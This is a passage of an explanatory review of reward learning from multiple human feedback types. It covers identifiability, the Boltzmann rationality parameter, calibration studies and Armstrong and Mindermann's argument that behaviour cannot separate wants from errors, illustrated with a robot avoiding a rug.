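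This ordering limits what combining sources can achieve. Someone with unlimited noisy comparisons of whole routes gains nothing from noisy demonstrations in the same environment, because they could already predict the demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that when neither source is finer than the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. In that case, each source distinguishes some pair of reward functions that the other cannot, and the combined data distinguishes both pairs.

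One example uses two kinds of numerical data: the total reward of each finished run, and the average reward that would follow from each possible next move. The totals distinguish a clean turn from a skid but don't fully show when in the run the reward arrived, while the averages show more about the timing but don't separate the two outcomes.

Skalse and colleagues found few opportunities to narrow the possible rewards by combining common sources in a fixed environment, where most seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity. Most sources still provide enough information to compute the best policy in that environment. But if a source reveals only average results, the learned reward for an action could be almost anything in a new environment where that action leads to different results. They suggest using data from several environments to address this.

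### Few answers, many answers and a single room

The most informative type of feedback can depend on how much feedback the person gives. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Ali Larian and co-authors measure how much of the space of reward weights remains possible in a small grid world when the person chooses perfectly. After five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons and corrections, and stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

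Demonstrations do well early because each one provides an inequality for every action the person could have taken along the way, whereas a piece of feedback of any other type provides only one. Comparisons eventually do better because they can set any two routes against each other, including two bad ones or two that start in different places. With up to 20 pieces of feedback, though, comparisons came close to demonstrations but didn't overtake them. Stops stay behind because they compare a route only with a halted version of itself.

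Comparisons provably narrow the possible rewards most in the long run, because every inequality from a demonstration, correction or stop could also have come from a comparison. A complete set of comparisons therefore makes the other types redundant. Combining types helps when feedback is scarce, particularly if people volunteer the important feedback. In grid worlds with lava, randomly chosen stops led to better inferred rewards than randomly chosen comparisons. This was because the stops clustered where the robot was about to enter the lava, while two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it.

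Larian and colleagues also combined demonstrations with a second type of feedback, using an algorithm that picked the most informative layouts and feedback. They reached almost no loss in layouts the robot hadn't seen. Demonstrations alone did about as well with the same algorithm, so the result doesn't show that the combination was necessary.

No combination of feedback types can separate the penalties for two features that always occur together in the room where the feedback is given. Suppose the rug covers exactly the floorboards that creak. Comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stops then all depend on the total penalty for rug and creaking, and none of them shows how much comes from each. Feedback from a second room with creaking boards and no rug would show this.

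Larian and colleagues prove this for any two environments where the second allows a contrast between features that the first doesn't. They add a component to the true weights that doesn't change the difference in reward between any two routes in the first room, such as a larger penalty for rug and an equally smaller one for creaking. Every inequality from that room still holds, but a large enough component reverses a preference in the second. Across 200 random layouts of a small grid, the region left by a full set of optimal demonstrations varied from a thin wedge to a much wider one.

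### People who sometimes choose the worse option

The half-spaces appear only because β has gone to infinity, so the argument assumes a planner that never picks the worse option. If the person does make a mistake, a single one permanently rules out the true reward function. At β = 1, where the person prefers the route round the rug 88% of the time, there is a 47% chance of at least one mistake in five comparisons. An observer who then treats the answers as hard constraints has both c ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0, and has to conclude that the rug doesn't matter.

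Defenders of combining can reply that the half-spaces don't need perfect choices if the observer counts repeated answers. For any two options in the same choice set, the Boltzmann formula gives

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β · [r(a) − r(b)])

For any positive β, this ratio is above 1 exactly when a has the higher reward. The same 88% and the earlier 55% rate of stopping the robot before a straight crossing are both majorities. With enough observations to be sure of both, c is greater than 0 and g is less than 2c, whatever the βs for comparisons and stops are. This is the same region as before, except for its edges. Demonstration frequencies also follow the order of the rewards for any positive β, so they rank all the routes, including the ones the person seldom takes.

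Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a similar result for policies learned from demonstrations in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong positive β still ranks all policies correctly, because the error multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor. A model that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators tolerates no departure from that assumption. The Boltzmann result doesn't extend to every model of noisy choice. In the maximum-entropy model, a common alternative, the person also values keeping their later actions varied, and the action they take most often may not be the best one.

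The feasible reward set is also no smaller than the region the majorities mark out. Xing shows that if each pair of options can have its own β, every reward function that agrees with the majorities fits the frequencies exactly. The observer only has to set each β to the log-odds of the choice divided by the reward gap. These three people, for example, would all produce the same 88% and 55%:

| Value of the goal, g | Cost per square of rug, c | β for comparisons | β for stops |
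|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One of these rewards gives no value to the robot's arrival, and another makes it worth crossing almost two squares of rug. The observer loses information about the size of reward differences. If β is the same for every comparison, the frequencies still show the relative sizes of the differences among the compared routes, but not how large they are relative to the difference behind the stops. The observer therefore can't tell how many squares of rug the goal is worth. If β also changes from question to question, as Xing allows, the observer loses the relative sizes within a feedback type too, and only the order of each pair remains.

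A robot that knows where each plan will lead can choose between plans using only the order of the routes, from best to worst, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can either clip the corner of the rug or take a slippery path that leads round the rug half the time and straight across it otherwise. If going round is worth 2 and crossing is worth 0, the slippery path is worth 1 on average. The robot should clip the corner if that is worth 1.5 and take the slippery path if clipping is worth only 0.5, yet the three routes rank the same in both cases.

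More varied questions can recover some of this. If the person usually stops the robot before it crosses two squares of rug but usually lets it cross half a square, then g lies between half of c and twice c, and rugs of intermediate widths would narrow the range further. Econometricians use the same idea in maximum score estimation, which in effect assumes only that people pick the better option more often than not. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) notes that this method can identify weights up to a common multiplier, even when the amount of noise varies in unknown ways. However, its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with a hundred times for most standard methods.

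Even learning which of two options has the higher reward can take many answers. By Xing's lower bound, if β is 0.2 and the reward gap is 1, an observer must see whether the person presses the stop button at least 82 times to have at most a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. Comparison feedback, with a β of 1 and a gap of 2, requires at least two answers.

An observer can also infer the wrong order of rewards when the data show the right one. One of Xing's examples has three options with the same rewards as the three routes. Applied to the rug, the person prefers the route round it to the corner route 60% of the time, the route round it to the one straight across 60% of the time, and the corner route to the one straight across 88% of the time. The majority choice is correct in every pair, but the standard fit with a single β ranks the corner route highest, because its one large win outweighs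 the best route's two narrow wins.

Default habits make the reward even harder to infer. Someone who stops the robot 55% of the time might slightly prefer that it carry on but tend to press buttons out of habit. Xing proves that if each pair of options can have its own default tendency, any reward function fits the choices.

Without such habits, the majorities give the correct half-spaces, but the robot may still face a choice that they don't settle. Suppose the true weights are g = 1 and c = 1, and an observer assumes that β is 1 for both stops and comparisons, when it is really 0.2 for stops. From the 55% stop rate, the observer would then infer that g is 1.8. This estimate agrees with both majorities, but the robot will drive over a square and a half of rug to reach the goal, when the person would rather it stood still.

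## The case that each feedback type's rationality must be measured

The robot in the last example drives over the rug because the observer assumed a β of 1 for stops when the true value was 0.2. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that engineers should measure β for each feedback type instead of assuming it. They keep Jeon and colleagues' framework but object to how researchers usually choose β. Many leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others use a rule of thumb to give every feedback type the same value. Steering a robot through a whole task is often harder than picking the better of two finished attempts, so a shared value will probably be too high for demonstrations or too low for comparisons.

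A wrong β matters more when feedback types are combined. Skalse and Abate proved that with one type and unlimited data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. But two types rescale it differently unless both βs are wrong by the same factor. In the rug example the factors differed, so the observer overvalued the goal relative to the rug.

### Calibration

Ghosal and colleagues measure β with a reward function that the robot already knows. They give the person this calibration reward, r′, and ask for feedback as if r′ were what the person wanted. The choice set and the grounding are also known, which leaves β as the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula. The estimate, written β̂, is the value that makes the person's choices c₁ to cₙ most likely:

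β̂ = argmax Σᵢ [β · r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β · r′(c))]

where the inner sum runs over every option c in the choice set. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives a simple rule: β̂ is the value at which the formula predicts the average reward that the person actually earned. The predicted average rises with β, so at most one value satisfies the rule.

Suppose an engineer tells the person to pretend that reaching the goal is worth 1 and each square of rug costs 1. The route round the rug is then worth 1, the route over its corner 0 and the route straight across −1. The person gives twelve demonstrations, eight round the rug, three over the corner and one straight across, with an average value of 0.58. The formula predicts that average when β is about 1, which gives β̂ for demonstrations. The robot then sets off straight across 20 times, and the person stops it 11 times. Stopping is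 worth 1 more than crossing, so β̂ for stops is log(11/9), or about 0.2. With these two values, the observer in the earlier example would have valued the goal correctly.

Twenty stops give only a rough estimate, though, with a standard error of about 0.45, so the true β for stops could easily be 0 or 1. A calibration reward with higher stakes would help. If halting were worth 5 more than crossing and the person's β stayed at 0.2, they would stop the robot 73% of the time, and the standard error would fall to about 0.1. Calibration can also fail when people are reliable. Someone with a β of 1 who compares the best route with the worst 20 times has an 8% chance of making no mistakes, which would make β̂ infinite and lead the observer to treat every later answer as certain. A prior that makes very large values of β unlikely would prevent this.

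In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues estimated each β̂ from 20 pieces of feedback, five on each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards. The average error in β̂ was about 0.05 for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They then inferred the unknown reward from only five pieces of feedback. Calibration took four times as much feedback as that, so it makes sense only if the robot can reuse β̂ for many tasks.

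The measured value also depends on how the choice is modeled. In the paper's model of the stop, the person sees the whole planned route and picks when it should end, so the choice set contains every possible stopping time. We can't simply use a β̂ from that model in the two-option formula for stopping or carrying on.

### Why it is usually safer to guess low

When no good estimate of rationality is available, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low rather than too high. They support this with three propositions about an observer who sees a choice c_h and assumes a rationality of β̂.

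Their third proposition concerns mistakes. Suppose that under the true reward r*, the person's choice falls short of the best option c* by δ. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes a term for c*, so the whole denominator is at least as large as that term:

P(c_h | r*, β̂) ≤ exp(β̂ · r*(c_h)) / exp(β̂ · r*(c*)) = exp(−β̂δ)

If the person picks the straight crossing over the route round the rug, δ is 2. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is then at most 82% if β̂ is 0.1, 14% if it is 1, and 0.005% if it is 5. The higher the assumed β, the more strongly a single mistake counts as evidence against the true reward.

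The second proposition is that the observer becomes more confident as β̂ rises. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the term for c_h gives the observer's belief after the choice:

P(r | c_h) ∝ P(r) / (1 + Σ exp(β̂ · [r(c) − r(c_h)]))

with the sum running over the options the person turned down. At β̂ = 0, the denominator is the same for every reward function, so the observer learns nothing. As β̂ grows towards infinity, the denominator becomes infinite for any reward function under which some other option was better, and the observer rules that function out. This argument covers only the two extremes. In between, confidence doesn't have to rise steadily.

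The first proposition, that the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂ if the person always chooses the best option, is false. It would make underestimating a perfect person's rationality harmless, but its proof compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim fails once the denominators are included. Suppose the true gap in reward between two routes is 1 and the observer is also considering a gap of 2. At β̂ = 1, a correct choice has a probability of 73% under the first and 88% under the second, so the observer favours the wrong one. A weaker claim holds for comparisons between two options. At any positive β̂, the correct choice has a probability above 50% under a reward function that ranks the options correctly and below 50% under one that reverses them. With three or more options, even this can fail, because a reward function that puts the chosen option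 a close second and everything else far behind may fit better than the true one.

The propositions show how overestimating β can do harm, but not how much more harm it does than underestimating β, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the person values the three routes at 2, 1 and 0. The robot initially gives equal probability to these values and to the reverse, 0, 1 and 2, which would mean the person likes the rug. It receives one comparison between the best and worst routes, and two demonstrations. It knows that β is 1 for the comparison but has to assume a value for the demonstrations. It then adopts whichever reward function is more probable, and tosses a coin if they tie.

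| True β for demonstrations | Assumed β for demonstrations | Chance the robot picks the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 74% |
| 1 | 1 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 88% |

Overestimating β tenfold lowers the robot's performance by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for a tenfold underestimate. At an assumed β of 0.1, the demonstrations have so little weight that the comparison always determines the outcome, and the robot does as well as it would with the comparison alone. At an assumed β of 1, two careless demonstrations can outweigh a careful comparison, and the robot would have done better without them.

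*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an independent test that paired simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, with every assumed value of β, over 30 random seeds. With little data, the method worked best when the assumed β was deliberately set below the demonstrator's true β. The pattern changed with more demonstrations, but overall a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate.

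The advice can be wrong when feedback is plentiful. In the earlier example, assuming a β for stops five times too high made the goal seem worth 1.8 squares of rug instead of one. A robot that assumed a β five times too low would do worse. It would infer a gap of 5 between halting and crossing, conclude that arriving has a value of −3, and refuse to move even when it could reach the goal without touching the rug. Ghosal and colleagues inferred rewards from only five pieces of feedback, where overestimating β is the bigger danger. Underestimating it still made the inferred reward values less accurate, although the robot's behaviour was about as good.

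### What fitting β can do about biased people

Ghosal and colleagues ran most of their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with squares of four colours and a goal in one corner. They considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, each giving every colour a value, and scaled them all to the same overall size. Without this scaling, a default β of 1 would have no definite meaning. They measured regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as one that knows the true reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

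One experiment compared a default observer, which always assumed a β of 1, with a fitted observer, which estimated β through calibration, and an oracle, which knew the true β. When the simulated person chose badly, the fitted observer had much lower regret than the default observer and nearly matched the oracle. When the person was more reliable than the default observer assumed, assuming a β of 1 added little regret.

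Real people also make systematic errors, which the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of them:

- **Myopia**, where the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- **Extremal bias**, where they focus on the most intense moment of a route.
- **Optimism or pessimism**, where they misjudge how likely good outcomes are.

The simulated people still chose by the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, but applied it to distorted values. The oracle now had access to the exact bias.

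Fitting β improved learning from myopic and extremal demonstrations. With both biases, average regret was 0.37 for the default observer, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the oracle. The default observer had the same β as the person but overestimated how closely their choices followed the true reward. Fitting β lets the observer treat part of the bias as noise and give the feedback less weight. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, over a narrower range of bias, but made no significant difference for myopic stops.

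Measuring β̂ on the calibration rewards didn't help with optimism, because the fitted value varied a good deal from one reward function to another and was often wrong for a new one. At the most extreme levels of optimism and pessimism, all the candidate reward functions reproduced the person's behaviour about equally badly.

Extreme myopia caused a subtler failure. The fitted β hardly varied between reward functions and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, yet the fitted observer still did worse than the oracle. Almost every candidate reward function explained the behaviour equally well, so the observer couldn't identify the true one. An engineer who checked only that β̂ was stable and that the model fitted the data would have missed the problem.

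Some biases affect one feedback type and not another. Someone who misjudges how far the robot will slide may give poor demonstrations, but the error doesn't affect how they compare two finished routes. A robot that could recognise such a bias could ask for comparisons instead. Ghosal and colleagues still warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational, especially where safety is at stake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that models of people should include their reasons for acting, which a reward function can't fully capture.

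### Which feedback to ask for

A robot that can choose its questions uses β twice, to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues measure how informative a question is by how much, on average, its answer would change the robot's beliefs about the reward.

When all three feedback types had the same β, demonstrations were the most informative at high β. At low β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even though a person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible route.

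The three routes show part of the reason. The corner route is worth 1 whether the person values the routes at 2, 1 and 0 or at 0, 1 and 2, so demonstrating it doesn't help the robot tell which values the person holds. The person demonstrates it 33% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 5% of the time at β = 3. A comparison between the other two routes removes this option. Comparisons lose their advantage when the robot doesn't know what to ask about. If the person might care about any one of ten objects in the room, most comparisons will concern an object that doesn't matter to them, while a careful demonstrator will avoid the object that does.

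This undermines the common rule of thumb of beginning with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues' simulations also favoured starting with demonstrations, as did those in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a later paper by Ghosal's co-author Daniel Brown and others. But both sets of simulations assumed that people choose perfectly. If the demonstrator is unreliable, the robot may do better to start with comparisons.

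Ghosal and colleagues then gave each feedback type its own β: 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. They tested four robots, which chose questions using either the correct βs or the default of 1, and interpreted the answers using either. Choosing questions with the correct βs made a large difference, because the default doesn't reflect how much more reliable the comparisons were. Once a robot asked for comparisons, interpreting them with the default β, which was too low, did relatively little harm.

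The result was different when the robot assumed a β of 10 for every feedback type and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Even with the wrong βs, the robot mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable type. But it gave the answers far too much weight, so correcting the βs used to interpret them helped most. An engineer who guesses low therefore avoids overconfidence but may still end up with a robot that asks for the wrong kind of feedback.

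### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions, displayed as a value for each colour of square, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the robot move six times a second and keep moving in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

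The researchers fitted β to the feedback for four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. They repeated this with each reward function left out in turn, which gave 35 trials.

| Feedback used | Result of fitting β, compared with a default of 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot selects from both | Better, by a larger margin | 0.0001 |

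The participants made few mistakes in their comparisons, so calibration had little to correct. Calibration helped most when the robot could choose between feedback types and so avoid the bad demonstrations.

The study shows that calibration can help with real human errors, whose form nobody specified in advance. It doesn't show how much calibration would help elsewhere, because the benefit depends on how awkward the researchers made the controls. The 35 trials also carry less information than trials from 35 separate people would, because each participant contributed five, and any two of a participant's trials share three of their four calibration rewards. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so practice may have widened the difference between the two types. The study didn't include stops, corrections or language.

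The more basic limitation is that the researchers assigned all five reward functions, so the participants never taught the robot anything they wanted themselves. The study therefore tests whether β carries over from one assigned reward to another, but a household robot would need β to carry over to the person's own reward.

### From an assigned reward to a person's own

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their experiments assume that "we can 'incept' a calibration reward function" into a person's head, and they say that how to obtain β in practice is an open question. They chose calibration as a simple way to test whether an accurate β matters. As an alternative, they suggest marginalising over the unknown reward, which means fitting β to ordinary feedback by averaging the feedback's likelihood over all the reward functions the person might have. But behaviour depends only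 on β times the reward, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* stresses, so the result would depend on what the observer assumed about the size of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that β isn't identifiable without a calibration reward.

Ghosal and colleagues defend calibration by citing a driving study by Schrum and others. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to correct the steering of a simulated car in twelve recorded drives towards an orange ball. A neural network learned how each person tended to err by comparing their corrections with the right answers from a route planner, and it improved their corrections by 63% on a calibration drive it hadn't seen. The learned styles tracked whether people turned the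 wheel too far or not far enough, and too early or too late, all habits that a single β would treat as noise.

This is good evidence that people's errors are consistent from one assigned task to the next. But Schrum and colleagues assume that people give feedback predictably across tasks, and that each task has one right answer. They note that some drivers might prefer the scenic route to the fastest one. The method could treat that preference as an error and correct it.

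People may not adopt the reward they are assigned. If someone pursues a different goal, their choices will look like noise under the assigned reward, and β̂ will be too low. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) fits a shared reward function to players who all heard the same objective, assuming they all pursued it. It suggests testing this assumption by having people choose the recorded run that best achieves the goal and seeing whether their choices differ. A calibration study could use the same test.

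Calibration only needs the ratio between the βs to carry over to the real task. Suppose a person cares three times as much about their own living room as about coloured squares on a screen, and is otherwise just as careful. Every β̂ is then too low by a factor of three, so the observer will infer a reward function three times too large. With enough feedback, it will still get the trade-offs right, including how many squares of rug the goal is worth. But the ratio could easily change if, say, the person no longer sees a count of the steps each route spends on each colour, since this would make comparisons harder without affecting demonstrations.

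The ratio may also change over time. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents software for studying different kinds of human feedback, predicts that β will depend on the task, the user and the stage of training as well as the feedback type. An engineer may therefore have to repeat the calibration, or measure more than one β for each feedback type.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) assigns a β to each answer. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β. Even when the biased answer won three out of four training comparisons, models trained with this method were less likely to prefer biased answers than models trained in the usual way. The method also needs known answers, because it used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to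 correct the language model's judgements and further examples to decide how sharply β should fall.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu instead give each feature of the task its own β. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget about a nearby laptop. Their β is high for the cup's angle and close to zero for its distance to the laptop. From these demonstrations, a robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

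Calibration could make this mistake more likely. The reward function assigned during calibration lists everything that matters, so the person pays attention to all of it, and β̂ describes how well they choose with that list in front of them. At home they have no list, and they might drive the robot across the rug because they are thinking about the furniture. An observer using that β̂ will then conclude that they don't care about the rug.

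## The case that more feedback types cannot separate wants from errors

Calibration measures how reliably a person chooses, but it assumes that their errors follow the Boltzmann formula. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and prove that every reward function fits the observed behaviour under some planner. Their theorem concerns a single policy, but it extends to any number of feedback types.

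### Why every reward function fits

To separate this problem from a shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation. Watching for longer would teach this observer nothing. They allow any planner at all, and any reward function that gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. In symbols, the theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with

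p(R) = π

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. In the rug example, p describes someone who drives round rugs out of habit and would do so whether they loved rugs, hated them or didn't care. The person's behaviour rules out only the planners that couldn't produce it under any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. It also has a form in probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains some behaviour, an observer has to average over planners:

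P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

P(p) is the prior probability of each planner. The left-hand side can't be calculated without it, and the behaviour doesn't determine it.

Caution doesn't help the robot much either. Its regret is the difference between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and others that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. A reward function and its negative show why. If a policy earns V under R, it earns −V under −R, so the robot's regrets under the two add up to

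[V(best) − V(robot)] + [V(robot) − V(worst)] = V(best) − V(worst)

At least one of the two regrets must be half of their total or more, and choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the bound. Suppose the robot knows only that the three routes are worth either 2, 1 and 0 or 0, 1 and 2. Clipping the corner, which is worth 1 either way, has a regret of 1 in both cases, while each of the other routes has a regret of 2 in one case. The robot therefore can't guarantee a regret below 1, half of the maximum. Lazzati and Metelli's cautious robot relies on feedback to remove reward functions. No feedback would remove any here, so the robot would never improve on this guarantee.

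### Adding more feedback types

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss combining feedback types, but there are two simple ways to extend their proof.

One argument treats all of a person's feedback as a single policy in a larger environment. The robot might show the person two routes, hand over the controls, drive with the stop button within their reach, or wait for an instruction. What the person would do in all these situations makes up one policy, so the theorem already covers it. The reward function here scores only the robot's behaviour, but the proof works for any set of reward functions.

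The other is to give each feedback type its own planner and let all the planners share one reward function. With n types, the observer sees policies π₁ to πₙ and needs planners p₁ to pₙ such that

pᵢ(R) = πᵢ for every i

If each planner pᵢ returns πᵢ whatever reward function it receives, all n equations hold for any R. Sharing R across the feedback types adds no constraint, because none of these planners uses it. Each type's feasible reward set therefore contains every reward function, and so does their intersection.

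Less extreme planners than one that ignores what the person wants lead to the same result. Suppose that within each feedback type, the person either always picks the best option or always picks the worst, and the observer doesn't know which. As before, g is the value of reaching the goal and c is the penalty for each square of rug. The person prefers the route round the rug to the one straight across it, and stops the robot when it is about to cross.

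| Comparisons | Stops | What the feedback implies | Share of possible directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Always right | c ≥ 0 and g ≤ 2c | 43% |
| Always right | Always wrong | c ≥ 0 and g ≥ 2c | 7% |
| Always wrong | Always right | c ≤ 0 and g ≤ 2c | 7% |
| Always wrong | Always wrong | c ≤ 0 and g ≥ 2c | 43% |

Together, the four regions cover every possible pair of weights. The stop divides the plane along a new line, but the observer does not know whether the person stops robots for good reason, so it has to keep the regions on both sides. Language would add another line with the same problem. Combining types does help if the observer assumes that the person is either right in every type or wrong in every type. That assumption removes the two small regions and leaves about 85% of directions, but for every reward function that remains, its negative also remains.

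This reversal also works for noisy choices. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that pursues the opposite of the reward function it is given, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p₁ to pₙ fit the person's feedback with the reward function R, then −p₁ to −pₙ fit it equally well with −R. Suppose a person compares, stops and speaks with the frequencies from the earlier examples, as if the robot should avoid the rug. Under the reversed reading, crossing the rug is worth 2, clipping the corner or standing still is worth 1, and going round is worth 0.

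| What the person does | How often | If they want the rug avoided | If they want it crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the route round the rug over straight across | 88% | Usually picks the better route | Usually picks the worse route |
| Stops the robot as it is about to cross | 55% | Tends to halt a crossing they dislike | Tends to halt the crossing they most want |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | 45% | Favours the most useful instruction | Favours the least useful instruction |

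If the reward is negated and the βs in the Boltzmann formula change from 1, 0.2 and 1 to −1, −0.2 and −1, every predicted frequency stays the same. A person who acted against their own wishes so consistently would be very strange, but no further comparison, stop or sentence could be evidence against this interpretation.

Calibration avoids the problem only with a further assumption. It shows how the person behaves under an assigned reward r′, so any acceptable planner must reproduce that behaviour when given r′. For any other reward function R, we can define a planner that does this and also produces the person's everyday behaviour when given R. Calibration therefore rules out strange readings of the person's own wishes only if they make the same kinds of error when pursuing an assigned reward as when pursuing their own. It seems plausible that someone who reliably avoids penalized squares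 in an experiment doesn't act against their own wishes at home, but this is an assumption about planners that the calibration data can't establish.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle it

Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones, and a person who systematically defeats their own wishes hardly seems a simple hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They construct three degenerate explanations, which fit any policy π and tell us nothing useful about what the person wants:

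| Reading | Planner | Reward function | Someone who drives round the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to make exactly the movements they make |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Hates every movement they make and always picks the worst |

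They prove that all three degenerate readings are almost as short as any explanation can be. The shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate π by applying the planner to the reward function, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. Each is therefore longer than the shortest explanation by at most those few lines. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character, but they would have to know that explanation already.

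They also prove that any explanation and its reversal have similar complexity, because adding two minus signs to a program barely lengthens it. For example, an engineer can tell a robot to maximise a reward of −1 per square of rug or to minimise a reward of +1 per square, and the two programs are almost the same length.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent reading is still simple, and so are the greedy and anti-greedy readings, provided the planner can inspect the reward function's code. Penalising only complex reward functions favours the indifferent reading, whose reward is always 0, while penalising only complex planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three readings, but probably admits mixtures of them, such as one in which the person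 is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

To show that simplicity would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. One reason they give is that a sensible explanation has to specify how large each error is in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, people offered different amounts for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent and greedy readings need no such detail because they imply that people never make mistakes. Another reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract wants from behaviour without finding one.

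These reasons are weaker than the proofs. If brains really do produce behaviour by pursuing wants imperfectly, a sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The degenerate readings would then be slightly longer, because they have to generate π before wrapping it in something else. Even a slight difference could matter a good deal. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits would favour the shorter one by about a million to one. Physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people take that as evidence that those laws are more complex than some degenerate alternative. The conjecture may well be false, but that wouldn't let simplicity rule out the reversed reading. The proof about reversal doesn't depend on how complex people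 are, and it doesn't show which of the two readings is shorter.

Preferring simpler explanations helps a little more when feedback types are combined. Suppose someone's route comparisons and their use of the stop button both suggest that they dislike the rug. The explanation that both reflect what they want is probably shorter than one in which they compare routes well but press the button against their own wants. But the explanation that they act against their wants in both cases is about as short.

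### Asking people about their own mistakes

The obvious solution is for the robot to ask the person. If they say that driving across the rug was a mistake, the robot could discount that demonstration.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that judgements about mistakes vary too much to take at face value. In studies they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagreed about the rational response to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Answers about one's own values can depend on the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. An answer therefore partly reflects the person's culture and how the question was asked.

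Answering a question is also behavior, so an answer is another feedback type with its own planner. The reversed person, who wanted the rug crossed, can say that crossing it was a mistake and be wrong about that too.

*Normative assumptions*, an essay by Armstrong, describes an example in which someone receives either a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If we trust their expressions of regret, we conclude that they prefer the sword. But they may be rational and want to tell the truth, or they may be completely irrational, want to lie about their preference, and bungle the lie. Letting them try to influence which gift they get adds a second kind of evidence. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, they are probably rational. They could be rational about gifts and irrational about speech, or the other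 way round, but a planner that mixes the two is more complex, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it.

This works only because we decided at the start to trust what they said. Armstrong admits that such trust depends on context, such as whether the gift came from a beloved but formal relative. The more exceptions we add to the assumption, the less we can rely on simplicity. A sequel with the same main title, *Normative assumptions* (2017), considers training a machine on labelled examples of lies and biases, but objects that the labels are also human answers. If other people provide them, the machine is using some people's biases to judge those of others.

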